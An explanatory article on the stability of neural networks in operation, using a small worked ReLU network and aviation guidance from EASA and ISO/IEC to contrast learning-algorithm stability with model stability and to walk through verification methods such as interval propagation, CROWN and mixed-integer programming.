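# Stability of neural networks in operation: how predictions respond to input fluctuations and to changes in the model

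## Neural networks from training to operation

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of additions, multiplications and a simple cut-off rule. A developer sets its constants by running an optimisation procedure on examples. Once the network gives good enough answers on separate test examples, the developer deploys it on the machine where it will work, such as an aircraft computer or a server in a data centre. The finished network is stable in operation if its output stays within a stated tolerance when its input, or the network itself, changes slightly.

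A test score counts a neural network's right answers on a finite list of inputs, for the network in the form it had when tested. It therefore doesn't establish whether the network's predictions will remain stable in operation. An input that lies between two tested ones can produce a different answer, and so can a tested input after someone has compressed the network to fit a smaller chip.

Aviation has the most explicit vocabulary for this, because an authority must approve safety-critical equipment before it flies. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty of approving neural networks to existing standards, which assume that developers work from written requirements, whereas a network learns its behaviour from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach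 in a March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2), which covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (Level 2).

### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which could be two scaled sensor readings, and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

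y = 2·h1 − h2

The surrounding system raises an alert when y exceeds 0.4. That value is the decision threshold.

The numbers that multiply a variable are the weights: 1 and −1 in the first line, 1 and 1 in the second, 2 and −1 in the third. The −1 that stands alone in the second line is a bias, a constant that the network adds regardless of the input. The other two biases are zero. The six weights and three biases are the network's nine parameters, the only values that training can adjust. The intermediate values h1 and h2 form a hidden layer, and y forms the output layer. Large networks have many more layers and up to billions of parameters, but much of their computation is the same kind of arithmetic.

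The cut-off rule is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without it, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of x1 and x2. ReLU makes the output a surface of flat pieces joined along creases where x1 − x2 or x1 + x2 − 1 crosses zero.

Take the input (0.8, 0.3):

- x1 − x2 = 0.5, so h1 = 0.5.
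- x1 + x2 − 1 = 0.1, so h2 = 0.1.
- y = 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The output is above 0.4, so the system raises the alert. The margin, the distance between the output and the value at which the decision would change, is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Swapping the two readings to (0.3, 0.8) makes the difference x1 − x2 equal to −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. With h2 still at 0.1, y is −0.1. The system raises no alert, and the margin happens to be 0.5 again.

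A margin is a distance in the output, so the size of the sensor error that would use it up also depends on how steeply y responds to each input.

### The W-shaped process and the operating domain

Conventional development of aircraft systems follows a V. Engineers work down one arm from requirements to detailed design, then up the other arm, checking what they built against each level of requirements. In a report of 2020, EASA and the company Daedalean adapted the V to machine learning and arrived at a W, which EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) shows again. Its steps run in this order:

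1. Requirements and design for the system, then requirements for its machine-learning component
2. Data management
3. Learning process management, which covers the decisions that precede training
4. Model training
5. Learning process verification
6. Model implementation
7. Inference model verification and integration
8. Independent verification of the data and the learning
9. Verification of the component's requirements, then of the system's

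One can read the two dips of the W as developers building a learned model twice. Training produces a function that works in the development environment, and implementation turns it into a version that runs on the target hardware. Each has its own verification. EASA describes parts of the W as highly iterative, with findings at one step forcing developers to return to an earlier one.

The initial requirements include the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. For a landing aid with a camera that looks ahead at the runway, the conditions for the whole aircraft system would be factors such as weather, time of day and airport. The conditions for the model need to be described in more detail because its input is pixels. EASA's examples include the camera's brightness and contrast characteristics and the blur caused by vibration. For each such parameter,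 the developer states both a range and a distribution, since a permissible value can still be rare.

The ranges can depend on one another. At dusk a camera may need a longer exposure, so the same vibration blurs the image more, and a blur limit set for midday might be wrong. Describing the domain as a set of independent ranges would leave out these dependencies.

EASA calls the system-level description the operational domain and the description for the machine-learning component the operational design domain (ODD). Below, "operating domain" means the component-level ODD. Werner and colleagues point out that the car industry instead uses "ODD" for the system-level conditions.

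EASA distinguishes outliers from novelties. An outlier lies outside the range of at least one parameter, so a range check can find it. A novelty lies inside every stated range but would have fallen outside if the developer had included one more parameter. For example, a scratched lens cover would be a novelty for the landing camera if nobody had listed optical damage as a parameter, since brightness, contrast and blur might all be normal. No check against the existing parameters can find such a case, so a claim that a network is "stable throughout the operating domain" applies only to the domain as the developer defined it.

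### From data to a trained model

Data management starts from the operating domain because the examples have to represent it. In supervised learning, which Issue 2 concentrates on, each example pairs an input with the right answer, called a label. For the landing camera, an example could be an image labelled with the runway's position in it.

The developer divides the examples into three sets. The training set determines the parameters. The validation set helps to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. The test set measures the performance of the trained network. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two.

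Before training, the developer fixes the architecture, the training algorithm, the starting values of the parameters and the measures of success. EASA includes measures of stability among these and requires the developer to document acceptable levels in advance. It also wants the size of the perturbations (changes to the input or the model, whether random, systematic or deliberate) to be representative of the operating domain. Setting the levels first seems sensible, because a tolerance chosen after the results are known would tend to be one that the model meets.

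In each training step, the algorithm computes the network's output for an example, a cost function measures how far the output is from the label, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the cost. Suppose the label for (0.8, 0.3) in the small network were 1.0. The output of 0.9 would be 0.1 too low. Raising the weight 2 by a small amount raises y by half that amount, because the weight multiplies h1 = 0.5. The algorithm would therefore raise that weight slightly and make similar small corrections to other parameters. It would then repeat the process with other examples, often many thousands of times.

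The trained model is the network at the end of the loop. Verification then includes running the model on the test set and examining its stability under expected input fluctuations and its behaviour in adverse conditions. If the results are poor, the developer can collect more data or change the settings and train again. However, as EASA warns, another round may invalidate the test set and force the developer to assemble a new one. This is because choices made in response to a test score gradually fit the model to that test.

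### From the trained model to service

The trained model is usually in the format of the software that trained it and includes components used only in training. To convert it for operation, the developer first freezes it by deleting the gradients (the quantities used in training to determine which way to adjust each weight), turning the weights from variables into constants, and often translating it into another file format. The developer then optimises the model for the target machine, for instance by choosing arithmetic that its processor handles well, and builds it into software or hardware. The result is the inference model, the version that runs in operation. "Inference" here means computing the model's output for a given input.

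Developers may also compress the model. Pruning removes weights or units, and quantisation stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits. EASA treats both as optimisations that may affect behaviour, so it places them in the training stage, where the checks on the trained model cover them. Implementation should include only transformations that leave behaviour unchanged within stated tolerances.

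ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions, relies on tables of precalculated data that Werner and colleagues describe as hard to store on current certified aircraft hardware. One proposal replaces the tables with neural networks, which need much less memory but do not reproduce every entry exactly. A hybrid design called Safety Net therefore combines the networks with other methods to ensure that the compressed data stay correct.

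The developer then verifies the inference model separately by running the test set again, explaining any difference from the earlier result, and repeating the stability checks across the operating domain. Even a different mathematical library on the target machine can cause differences. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a research project carried out for EASA, also places the study of stability at both the trained-model and the inference-model stage, because real-world inputs are noisy or corrupted. One of its test cases is the transcription of air traffic controllers' speech, where background noise, accents and speaking rate vary and the target word error rate is 10%.

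The model's parameters do not change in operation. Issue 2 excludes online learning, in which the parameters keep changing with incoming operational data, and EASA will not accept such applications for now. The model is still monitored, because operating conditions can drift away from those in the training data.

All of this is still guidance. EASA calls its objectives a first usable set, and because some means of meeting the hardest ones do not yet exist, it will initially accept supervised learning in airborne equipment only below the two highest assurance levels. EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments had closed by September 2026, but EASA had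 not yet published its responses. The article also describes a newer edition of the concept paper, from June 2026, that adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more autonomous systems.

### What can change after a successful test

Four disturbances matter once a network has passed its tests. They differ in whether the input or the model changes:

| Disturbance | What changes | In the small network |
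| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy input | The input | x1 arrives as 0.78 when the true value is 0.80 |
| Conversion and compression | The model, before service | Rounding shifts some of the nine parameters, or pruning sets one to zero |
| Hardware fault | Usually the model, sometimes only one computation | A bit flips in the stored weight 2, or h1 comes out wrong once |
| Further training | The model | All nine parameters may move together |

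When only the input changes, the network still computes the same function, so stability depends on how that function behaves near the given input. An analyst can establish this for one set of parameters, and the result holds until the parameters change. A change to the model is harder to deal with because it can alter the output for every input at once, including inputs on which the old version passed. Evidence gathered on the old version applies to the new one only if someone shows that the difference between them is small enough.

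A "noisy" input may contain random sensor noise, a consistent shift from a badly calibrated camera, or a change chosen by an attacker. EASA defines an evasion attack as a search for small input changes that cause large changes in the output, and gives the example of someone projecting images onto a runway so that a landing aid reports an object there. Random noise is unlikely to push an input in the worst direction, which is the one an attacker looks for.

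Hardware faults are the hardest to classify as changes to the input or to the model. A flipped bit in memory changes the stored model until the bit is rewritten. A processor fault may corrupt a single intermediate value without changing the input or the stored parameters. Such a fault is easiest to treat as a change to the model that lasts for one computation. For hardware development, EASA mostly refers to existing aviation guidance, but it says that graphics processors, which run many neural networks, will need their own guidance.

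Further training, or fine-tuning, runs the training loop again on a finished model with new data. Developers do this to adapt the model to a related task or to changed conditions. The result is a new trained model, and EASA applies nearly all the objectives for data, learning and implementation to it again.

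## Stability of training and stability of the finished model

Fine-tuning a model or repeating its original training produces a new trained model. Two runs on identical data can give different networks because the parameters start at random values and some processors add numbers in a varying order. "Stability" can describe a training procedure, meaning how much the resulting network changes when something about the training changes, or a single trained network, meaning how much its output changes when its input or parameters change. Evidence of one kind of stability is easily mistaken for evidence of the other.

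### Learning-algorithm stability

A learning algorithm is stable if training yields a similar model when the training data or random choices change slightly. The best-known formal version is uniform stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). It is defined by comparing the models trained with and without one of the training examples.

Let S be a training set of m examples, and let S∖i be the same set without example i. A(S) is the model that the training algorithm A returns for S, and ℓ(A(S), z) is its loss on an example z, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

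|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

for every training set S of size m, every deleted example i and every possible example z. This makes β a worst case, since a single odd training set is enough to raise it.

A simple example is a procedure that ignores the inputs and always predicts the average of the m training labels, which lie between 0 and 1. Deleting one label moves the average by at most 1/m, so β is 1/m if the loss is the absolute error. With 1,000 examples, deleting one shifts the prediction by at most 0.001.

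Uniform stability matters mainly because of its link to generalisation, which means performing about as well on new data as on the training data. EASA calls the difference between the operational error and the training error the generalisation gap. It asks developers for a limit that the gap will stay under with a stated probability. If deleting an example barely changes the loss on that same example, the model did about as well on it as on one it had never seen, so its low training error is not just memorisation. Bousquet and Elisseeff turned this into a bound. For a loss between 0 and M, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training set:

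true error ≤ training error + 2β + (4mβ + M) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

For the averaging procedure with M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the terms after the training error add up to about 0.20 with 1,000 examples and about 0.02 with 100,000. The bound becomes tight with more data only if β falls faster than 1/√m, as 1/m does.

The bound limits an average error over the whole input distribution and does not limit how much predictions change between neighbouring inputs. It is also hard to use for neural networks, because nobody can retrain a network on every possible training set to find β. The original result assumes an algorithm without random choices, so network training needs an extended version of the theory. The consortium behind EASA's *MLEAP* research project computed several other kinds of generalisation bound for aviation tasks. These bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive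 for deep networks.

EASA suggests that developers use k-fold sampling, splitting the data into k parts and training k times, with a different part left out each time. The spread of the resulting models shows how much training typically varies. It cannot replace β in the formula, because β covers the worst case, which a handful of training runs will probably miss.

### Stability of a fixed network

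Model stability is the stability in operation defined at the start, and it too has a formula. Training is over, so the network is a fixed function f with parameters θ. For an input x, a tolerance τ and a set of perturbed versions of x, the network is stable at x if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ

for every x′ in that set. Where only the decision matters, the condition is that x′ and x lead to the same decision.

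*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) replaces the single tolerance with an upper limit u(X) and a lower limit l(X), which can differ from one input X to the next. The network is locally stable, meaning stable around X only, if its output f(Z) stays within these limits for every input Z in a region around X. This holds when the largest value that either f(Z) − u(X) or l(X) − f(Z) reaches in the region is zero or less.

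The small network from the previous section outputs 0.9 for the input (0.8, 0.3). If both readings may be off by up to 5%, the output ranges from 0.815 to 0.985. The network is locally stable around this input if the output is allowed to vary between 0.8 and 1.0, but not if it must stay between 0.85 and 0.95. A claim of stability means little unless it specifies the output limits and the input region.

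For a perturbation of the model, the input stays the same and the parameters change from θ to θ′. The network is stable under such changes if

|f_θ′(x) − f_θ(x)| ≤ τ

for every permitted θ′ and every x in the operating domain. The requirement for every x is important because the same change can have very different effects on different inputs. Suppose the weight 2 in the small network becomes 1.9. The output for (0.8, 0.3) falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and the output for (1, 0) falls from 2.0 to 1.9. For (0.3, 0.8) nothing changes, because the hidden value that the weight multiplies is zero. If a conversion alters the structure of the network, there may be no matching parameters to compare, and the developer has to compare the outputs of the old and new functions directly.

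A network can be stable under input perturbations but sensitive to small changes in the model. For example, y = 1000·ReLU(x) − 1000·ReLU(x) is zero for every input, so input errors don't affect its output. Raising the first weight by 0.1%, to 1001, turns the function into y = x for positive inputs, and the output at x = 1 changes from 0 to 1. The function y = 1000x is instead sensitive to input errors. For inputs between −1 and 1, changing its weight by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1, but an input error of 0.1 changes it by 100.

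The effects of input noise and model conversion can add up. Suppose sensor noise changes a trained model's output by at most 0.02, and conversion changes it by at most 0.05 on every permitted input. The converted model's output on a noisy input is then within 0.07 of the trained model's output on the clean input. However, the converted model's own response to noise could be as large as 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.12, because conversion may shift the clean and noisy outputs in opposite directions. A stability result for the trained model therefore does not carry over unchanged to the converted model.

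### Why neither kind implies the other

Two deliberately artificial training procedures show that learning-algorithm stability and model stability are independent.

Consider a procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same steep step function:

y = ReLU(1000(x − 0.5)) − ReLU(1000(x − 0.5) − 1)

Suppose a training procedure ignores its data and always returns the same model, whose output is 0 up to x = 0.5 and 1 from x = 0.501 onwards, with a ramp between them. Deleting a training example cannot change the model, so β, which limits how much such a deletion can change the loss, is 0, the best possible value. The model is still unstable near x = 0.5, where a sensor error of 0.001 can change the output from 0 to 1. With β = 0 and 1,000 examples, Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound puts the true error at most 0.04 above the training error. This makes the training error a reliable estimate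 of the true error, but both can be high. If the labels are unrelated to the step, the model may be wrong half the time.

A training procedure can be unstable even if the models it returns are stable. For example, a procedure could return a model that always outputs 0 if the number of training labels equal to 1 is even, and a model that always outputs 1 if that number is odd. Neither model's output depends on its input, so both are stable under input perturbations of any size. If each consists of a single bias, both are also stable under small parameter changes, since an error of 0.1 in the bias moves the output by 0.1. But deleting one training example with label 1 reverses every prediction and changes the loss on every example by 1, so β is 1 and training is as unstable as it can be. For 1,000 training examples, the bound then allows the true error to exceed the training error by about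 157, although neither error can be larger than 1.

Oddly, the parity procedure does generalise. It can only ever return one of two models, and with 1,000 examples each model's training error is probably close to its true error. EASA's concept paper gives a bound that captures this by using the complexity of the family of models instead of the sensitivity of training:

gap < √((d·ln(2m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

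Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible combination of labels. For the two constant models d is 1, since they can give a single input either label but cannot give two inputs different labels. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is below about 0.10. Uniform stability with a small β is therefore sufficient for generalisation but not necessary, and a large β doesn't mean that a particular model will perform badly in operation.

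Realistic procedures are less extreme, and the two kinds of stability may well improve together. For instance, a penalty on large weights tends to limit the influence of each training example and to flatten the learned function. But this is only a tendency, so an assessor can't infer one kind of stability from evidence of the other.

For a model that will never change, model stability is the more direct evidence because it describes the function that will run. Learning-algorithm stability matters more when the developer expects to retrain. For example, if a developer corrects one label and retrains with the parity procedure, the new model is also perfectly stable but contradicts the old one on every input.

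### EASA's three stability objectives

EASA's Issue 2 distinguishes the two kinds of stability and calls for model stability both before and after implementation. In its numbering, LM stands for learning management and IMP for implementation.

| Objective | What the developer examines | Perturbations that EASA names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM-11 | The learning algorithm | Replaced training examples, added noise and wrong labels; possibly also random starting values, optimisation methods and the tuning of settings |
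| LM-12 | The trained model | Expected fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise |
| IMP-09 | The inference model | Expected fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise |

The perturbations for LM-11 resemble Bousquet and Elisseeff's deletion of one training example, but EASA does not prescribe β or any other measure of stability. LM-11 requires only "an analysis", whereas LM-12 and IMP-09 require the developer to carry out and document a verification. EASA expects managing the effects of the LM-11 perturbations to help show that the learning process is both stable and repeatable.

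EASA distinguishes LM-11 from the other two objectives by phase. It places perturbations of the training data in the development phase, referring to section 6.4.1 of its 2020 report with Daedalean, while LM-12 and IMP-09 concern the operational phase. When EASA announced the 2020 report, it said the work rested on certain assumptions and a specific use case and had yet to be generalised. Issue 2 adds random starting values and the other training choices in the table to the report's possible sources of instability.

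Dividing stability by phase places a corrupted weight in memory among operational disturbances, although it isn't a fluctuation in the input. LM-12 and IMP-09 refer only to input fluctuations, so a developer could meet both without examining any change to the parameters. EASA deals with deliberate changes to the model under other objectives (LM-06, IMP-04 and IMP-06), which cover compression, conversion and the preservation of the model's properties. The phrase "stability of the inference model" in a compliance document therefore doesn't necessarily cover changes to the model.

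For both LM-12 and IMP-09, EASA wants verification throughout the operating domain, including ordinary cases, edge cases (where one parameter has an unusual value) and corner cases (where several do at once). EASA's later check that verification is complete includes full coverage of the operating domain for the trained model's stability, but has no matching item for the inference model. This may be an oversight, since EASA already wants the same coverage under IMP-09.

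EASA applies this distinction to purchased models. For LM-11, a buyer may rely on the supplier's documentation if that documentation is good enough. If the purchased model still needs conversion into an inference model, the buyer has to meet both LM-12 and IMP-09. If the supplier has already verified an inference model on a target machine, IMP-09 still applies. This makes sense because a buyer can test a purchased network with noisy inputs but usually can't repeat the training that produced it.

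In a preliminary assessment, the consortium working for EASA rated statistical methods suitable for assessing the stability of the training algorithm, the trained model and the inference model. It rated formal methods, which use mathematical proof, suitable only for the two models, because it considered the training algorithm probably too large for them.

### Stability or robustness?

EASA pairs each model-stability objective with a robustness objective, which is LM-13 for the trained model and IMP-10 for the inference model. Stability concerns expected fluctuations, which for a landing camera would include ordinary pixel noise on a clear day, while robustness concerns adverse conditions, which would include fog. EASA's robustness tests also include inputs from outside the operating domain and, for the trained model, cases designed to disrupt it.

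The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because edge and corner cases appear under both headings. The two kinds of test can be distinguished by what the developer compares. Given a foggy image, the developer would test stability by adding the expected sensor noise and checking how far the output moves, and would test robustness by checking whether the model finds the runway at all. A network that confidently outputs the same wrong position with and without the added noise would pass the stability test and fail the robustness test.

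ISO and IEC divide the subject differently. Their published standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), defines stability as the "extent to which the output of a neural network remains the same" when its inputs change. It treats stability as one of several properties used to assess robustness, and the input changes may be natural or adversarial. A developer can ask a closed question about stability (does the variation stay under this threshold?) or an open one (what is the largest region in which the output is stable?). The consortium working for EASA attributes the disagreement to the scope of the ISO/IEC term "robustness", which has to hold under "any" condition, including regular inputs as well as adverse ones.

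Draft standard 24029-3, on statistical methods, has a new definition of stability: the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input" (ISO/IEC, 2025). Specifying the perturbations is an improvement, since almost any network is stable under some changes and unstable under others. However, replacing "extent" with an ability to produce invariant output makes stability closer to a yes-or-no property than a matter of degree. This suits a classifier, whose label either changes or does not, better than a network that outputs a number, because almost any noise changes some decimal place of the number.

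For numerical outputs, the draft uses the term "sensitivity", which it defines as the ability to keep the output within a certain neighbourhood, or the variation of the model's confidence, when the input varies. Model stability as defined above, with a stated tolerance, therefore covers both of the draft's terms. The 2023 ISO/IEC standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies, which is nearly the opposite of the draft's definition. A note to the 2023 definition describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input change is informative, which seems to contradict the definition.

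According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "sensitivity" for the change in output when an input is perturbed. High sensitivity in this sense is usually a weakness, whereas in the main sense of the ISO/IEC draft it would be a strength. The FAA also counts every output for an input inside the operating domain as intended behaviour and uses "unintended behaviour" only for inputs outside it. By that definition, a network that changes its answer because of slight sensor noise within the domain is unstable, but its behaviour is not unintended.

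The ISO/IEC definitions of stability all concern inputs to a neural network or AI system. None covers the training algorithm, so LM-11 has no equivalent under that name. In the draft's clause on deployment, ISO/IEC does mention one kind of model change, recommending a check that a change of arithmetic does not violate earlier thresholds, including those for stability.

ISO/IEC and EASA use "robustness" and "stability" differently, which can mislead readers of test reports. A supplier who reports robustness in the ISO/IEC sense may have tested only pixel noise. For EASA, that test would help with LM-12 or IMP-09 but would not satisfy the robustness objectives. Conversely, stability in the ISO/IEC sense may include small changes chosen by an attacker, which EASA would treat under robustness. Readers can judge what was tested more reliably from a report's list of perturbations than from its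 title.

### Status of the rules and standards

EASA is turning its guidance into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742, which responds to the EU AI Act. NPA 2025-07, the proposal mentioned earlier, is part of this task. The wording of LM-11, LM-12 and IMP-09 given above comes from Issue 2, so anyone relying on it should compare it with the June 2026 concept paper.

Manufacturers also need a common technical standard that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic accept. The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing one (ED-324/ARP6983). Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing before the end of 2025, expected the first release in mid-2026. They expected it to cover only levels C and D of the four main design assurance levels, because the working group had not agreed on guidance for the more critical levels A and B. In the abstract of *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*,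 a keynote for the 2026 DATE conference, Kirov still described the standard as under development.

EASA is mainly concerned about whether the standard will be ready in time for RMT.0742. The FAA objects to the standard's emphasis on development processes and would prefer more evaluation of the deployed system. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as sensitivity and then show that the deployed system meets them. This contrast between process and deployed system resembles the distinction between LM-11 and IMP-09, since evidence that training is repeatable concerns the process.

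ISO/IEC 24029-3 was a Draft International Standard in December 2025. ISO/IEC circulated it for comment with a warning that the text could change without notice, so its new definition of stability could also change.

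## How input fluctuations change a prediction

To show that a network is stable under input perturbations, a developer must determine how far the output can move while the input stays within a stated region. This can be done by hand for two inputs, but for thousands developers rely on software that often trades accuracy for speed. The strength of a stability claim therefore depends on the method used. All the methods below start from the region around a single input, so showing stability across a whole operating domain takes further argument.

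### Sensitivity around one input

The simplest measure is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input. At (0.8, 0.3) both hidden values of the small network are positive, so neither ReLU cuts anything off and the network reduces to

y = 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = x1 − 3·x2 + 1

The gradient is therefore (1, −3). Raising x1 by 0.01 raises y by 0.01, and raising x2 by 0.01 lowers y by 0.03. If each reading may be off by up to 0.1, the worst combination is x1 too low and x2 too high. The estimated drop from the gradient is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4, which takes y from 0.9 to 0.5. The alert stays on because 0.5 is still above its threshold of 0.4.

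This prediction holds only while the input stays on the same flat piece of the output surface, so input errors can matter even where the gradient is (0, 0). At (0.3, 0.5), for example, both hidden values are zero, so y is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0). Errors of 0.21 in each coordinate can move the input to (0.51, 0.29), where y is 0.44 and the system raises a false alert.

A Lipschitz constant covers all the pieces at once. It is a number L for which

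|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × (the largest change in any single input)

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The smallest valid L for a ReLU network comes from its steepest piece. The small network has four pieces, with gradients (1, −3), (2, −2), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). Adding the sizes of the two entries, since both inputs may move at once, gives 4, 4, 2 and 0, so the smallest valid L is 4.

A large network has too many pieces to list, so the usual shortcut is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. In the small network, moving both inputs by 0.1 changes each weighted sum in the first layer by at most 0.2, a factor of 2. In the output layer, changes of 1 in both h1 and h2 change y by at most 2 + 1 = 3. ReLU never enlarges a change, so the product, 6, is a valid global bound, but it is 50% too high. It assumes that h1 can fall and h2 can rise by their largest amounts together, but h1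 falls furthest when x1 drops and x2 rises equally, which leaves x1 + x2 unchanged. Such errors multiply with depth, so a bound that became 1.5 times too large at each of ten layers would end up almost 58 times too large.

Dividing the margin by L gives a certified radius, and input errors smaller than this radius provably cannot change the decision. The margin at (0.8, 0.3) is 0.5, so the bound of 6 certifies errors below 0.083 and the true constant of 4 certifies errors below 0.125. No larger radius is possible, because errors of 0.125 can move the input to (0.675, 0.425), where y is exactly 0.4 and the alert stops. The true constant does not always give the largest possible radius. At (0.3, 0.5) it certifies only errors below 0.1, although errors of up to 0.2 leave the decision unchanged.

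### Numerical tolerances and flipped decisions

When each reading may be off by 0.1, y can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3. Whether this counts as stable depends on what the system does with y. If it only compares y with 0.4, the decision never changes. If it displays y and the requirements allow a deviation of 0.2, the network does not meet them. Near the threshold, an output of 0.41 can change by much less than a tolerance of 0.05 and still fall below 0.4, so the system gives no alert.

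A tolerance set only as a percentage of the prediction allows almost no change when the prediction is close to zero. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, therefore used a fixed tolerance for small predictions. They studied Airbus prototypes that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads, and let each load vary by 5%. They allowed a predicted stress with an absolute value of up to 10 to change by up to 1 in either direction, and a larger one to change by up to 5% of its value.

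With these numbers, the allowance drops from 1 to 0.5 as the predicted stress passes 10 and returns to 1 only at a stress of 20. A load of zero gets no perturbation, since 5% of zero is zero. Neither is necessarily a problem in practice, but both affect what a "stable" verdict means.

A classifier with several outputs usually picks the largest one, so whether its prediction flips depends on the gap between that output and the others. Suppose the two leading outputs are 5 and 3 and each can move by 1.5. Their ranges, 3.5 to 6.5 and 1.5 to 4.5, overlap, so the ranges alone can't rule out a flip. But if the same input errors push both outputs up or down together, the gap may never close. A good proof therefore bounds the difference between the outputs directly.

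Stability is also desirable only where the right answer changes slowly with the input. The 2023 ISO/IEC standard on formal methods recommends stability properties for domains where the expected behaviour is fairly regular, and not for chaotic systems. A classifier has to change its answer somewhere between two classes, so its prediction should be stable only within a small radius around an input close to a genuine boundary.

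### Intervals, straight lines and exact answers

Suppose again that each reading in (0.8, 0.3) can be off by up to 0.1, so that x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4. To prove that no such error turns off the alert, a method must show that y stays above 0.4 everywhere in this box. A method is sound if it never labels an unstable case stable, and complete if, given enough time, it determines whether each case is stable.

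Interval propagation works out the lowest and highest possible value of each number in the network, one layer at a time:

- x1 − x2 lies between 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Both ends are positive, so h1 has the same range.
- x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.3.
- y = 2·h1 − h2 is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 and at most 2 × 0.7 − 0 = 1.4.

The lower limit of 0.3 is below the threshold, so we can't tell from this calculation whether the alert can disappear. The global Lipschitz bound gives the same limit, 0.9 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.3, because both methods combine values of h1 and h2 that cannot occur together. The value h1 = 0.3 occurs only at (0.7, 0.4), and h2 = 0.3 occurs only at (0.9, 0.4).

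Linear relaxation keeps track of how the hidden values depend on the inputs. The best-known version is CROWN, which Ducoffe and colleagues treat as equivalent to another method, DeepPoly. It places each hidden value between two straight-line functions. In the example, h1 needs no approximation because x1 − x2 is positive throughout the box. For h2, write s for x1 + x2 − 1. Since s can have either sign, the ReLU bends somewhere within its range. A straight line from the ReLU's value at s = −0.1, which is 0, to its value at s = 0.3, which is 0.3, never falls below the ReLU in between:

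h2 ≤ 0.75·s + 0.075

A larger h2 makes y smaller, so putting this upper limit in place of h2 gives a safe lower limit for y:

y ≥ 2(x1 − x2) − 0.75(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.075 = 1.25·x1 − 2.75·x2 + 0.675

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.7, 0.4), where it equals 0.45. This is above 0.4, so linear relaxation proves the alert is stable.

The upper limit on y requires a line that stays below the ReLU. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works. A slope of 0 gives y ≤ 1.4, and a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 1.3, which is the true maximum. CROWN sets the slope by a fixed rule, while its extension α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the final limit as tight as possible.

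Tracking dependence matters more in deeper networks. *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) checks whether the first output of a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 always exceeds the second. Plain intervals give overlapping ranges of 0 to 10 for the first output and −4 to 4 for the second. Carrying exact formulas through the network, and using plain intervals only where a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, gives 2 to 8 and −1 to 1, which proves that the first output is always larger. With one more layer, this method gives overlapping ranges too, −1 to 4 and 0 to 1. DeepPoly still proves the property, with ranges of 2 to 5 and 0 to 1, although its upper bound of 5 is loose because the first output never exceeds 3.5.

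Exact methods treat the bend itself as a choice between two cases. Mixed-integer programming adds a variable δ, which can only be 0 or 1, for each ReLU that could go either way. In the form that Ducoffe presents, the conditions for h2 are

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ s, h2 ≤ 0.3·δ, h2 ≤ s + 0.1·(1 − δ)

The constants 0.3 and 0.1 come from the interval calculation. The solver then looks for the smallest y in each case:

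- With δ = 0, the conditions force h2 = 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The smallest value of y = 2(x1 − x2) is 0.8, at (0.7, 0.3).
- With δ = 1, they force h2 = s and x1 + x2 ≥ 1. The smallest value of y = x1 − 3·x2 + 1 is 0.5, at (0.7, 0.4).

The true minimum is therefore 0.5, and the alert is stable. If δ could also take values between 0 and 1, the four conditions would allow every value up to the straight line used above, and the minimum would go back to 0.45. Mixed-integer solvers solve this easier problem to rule out cases quickly.

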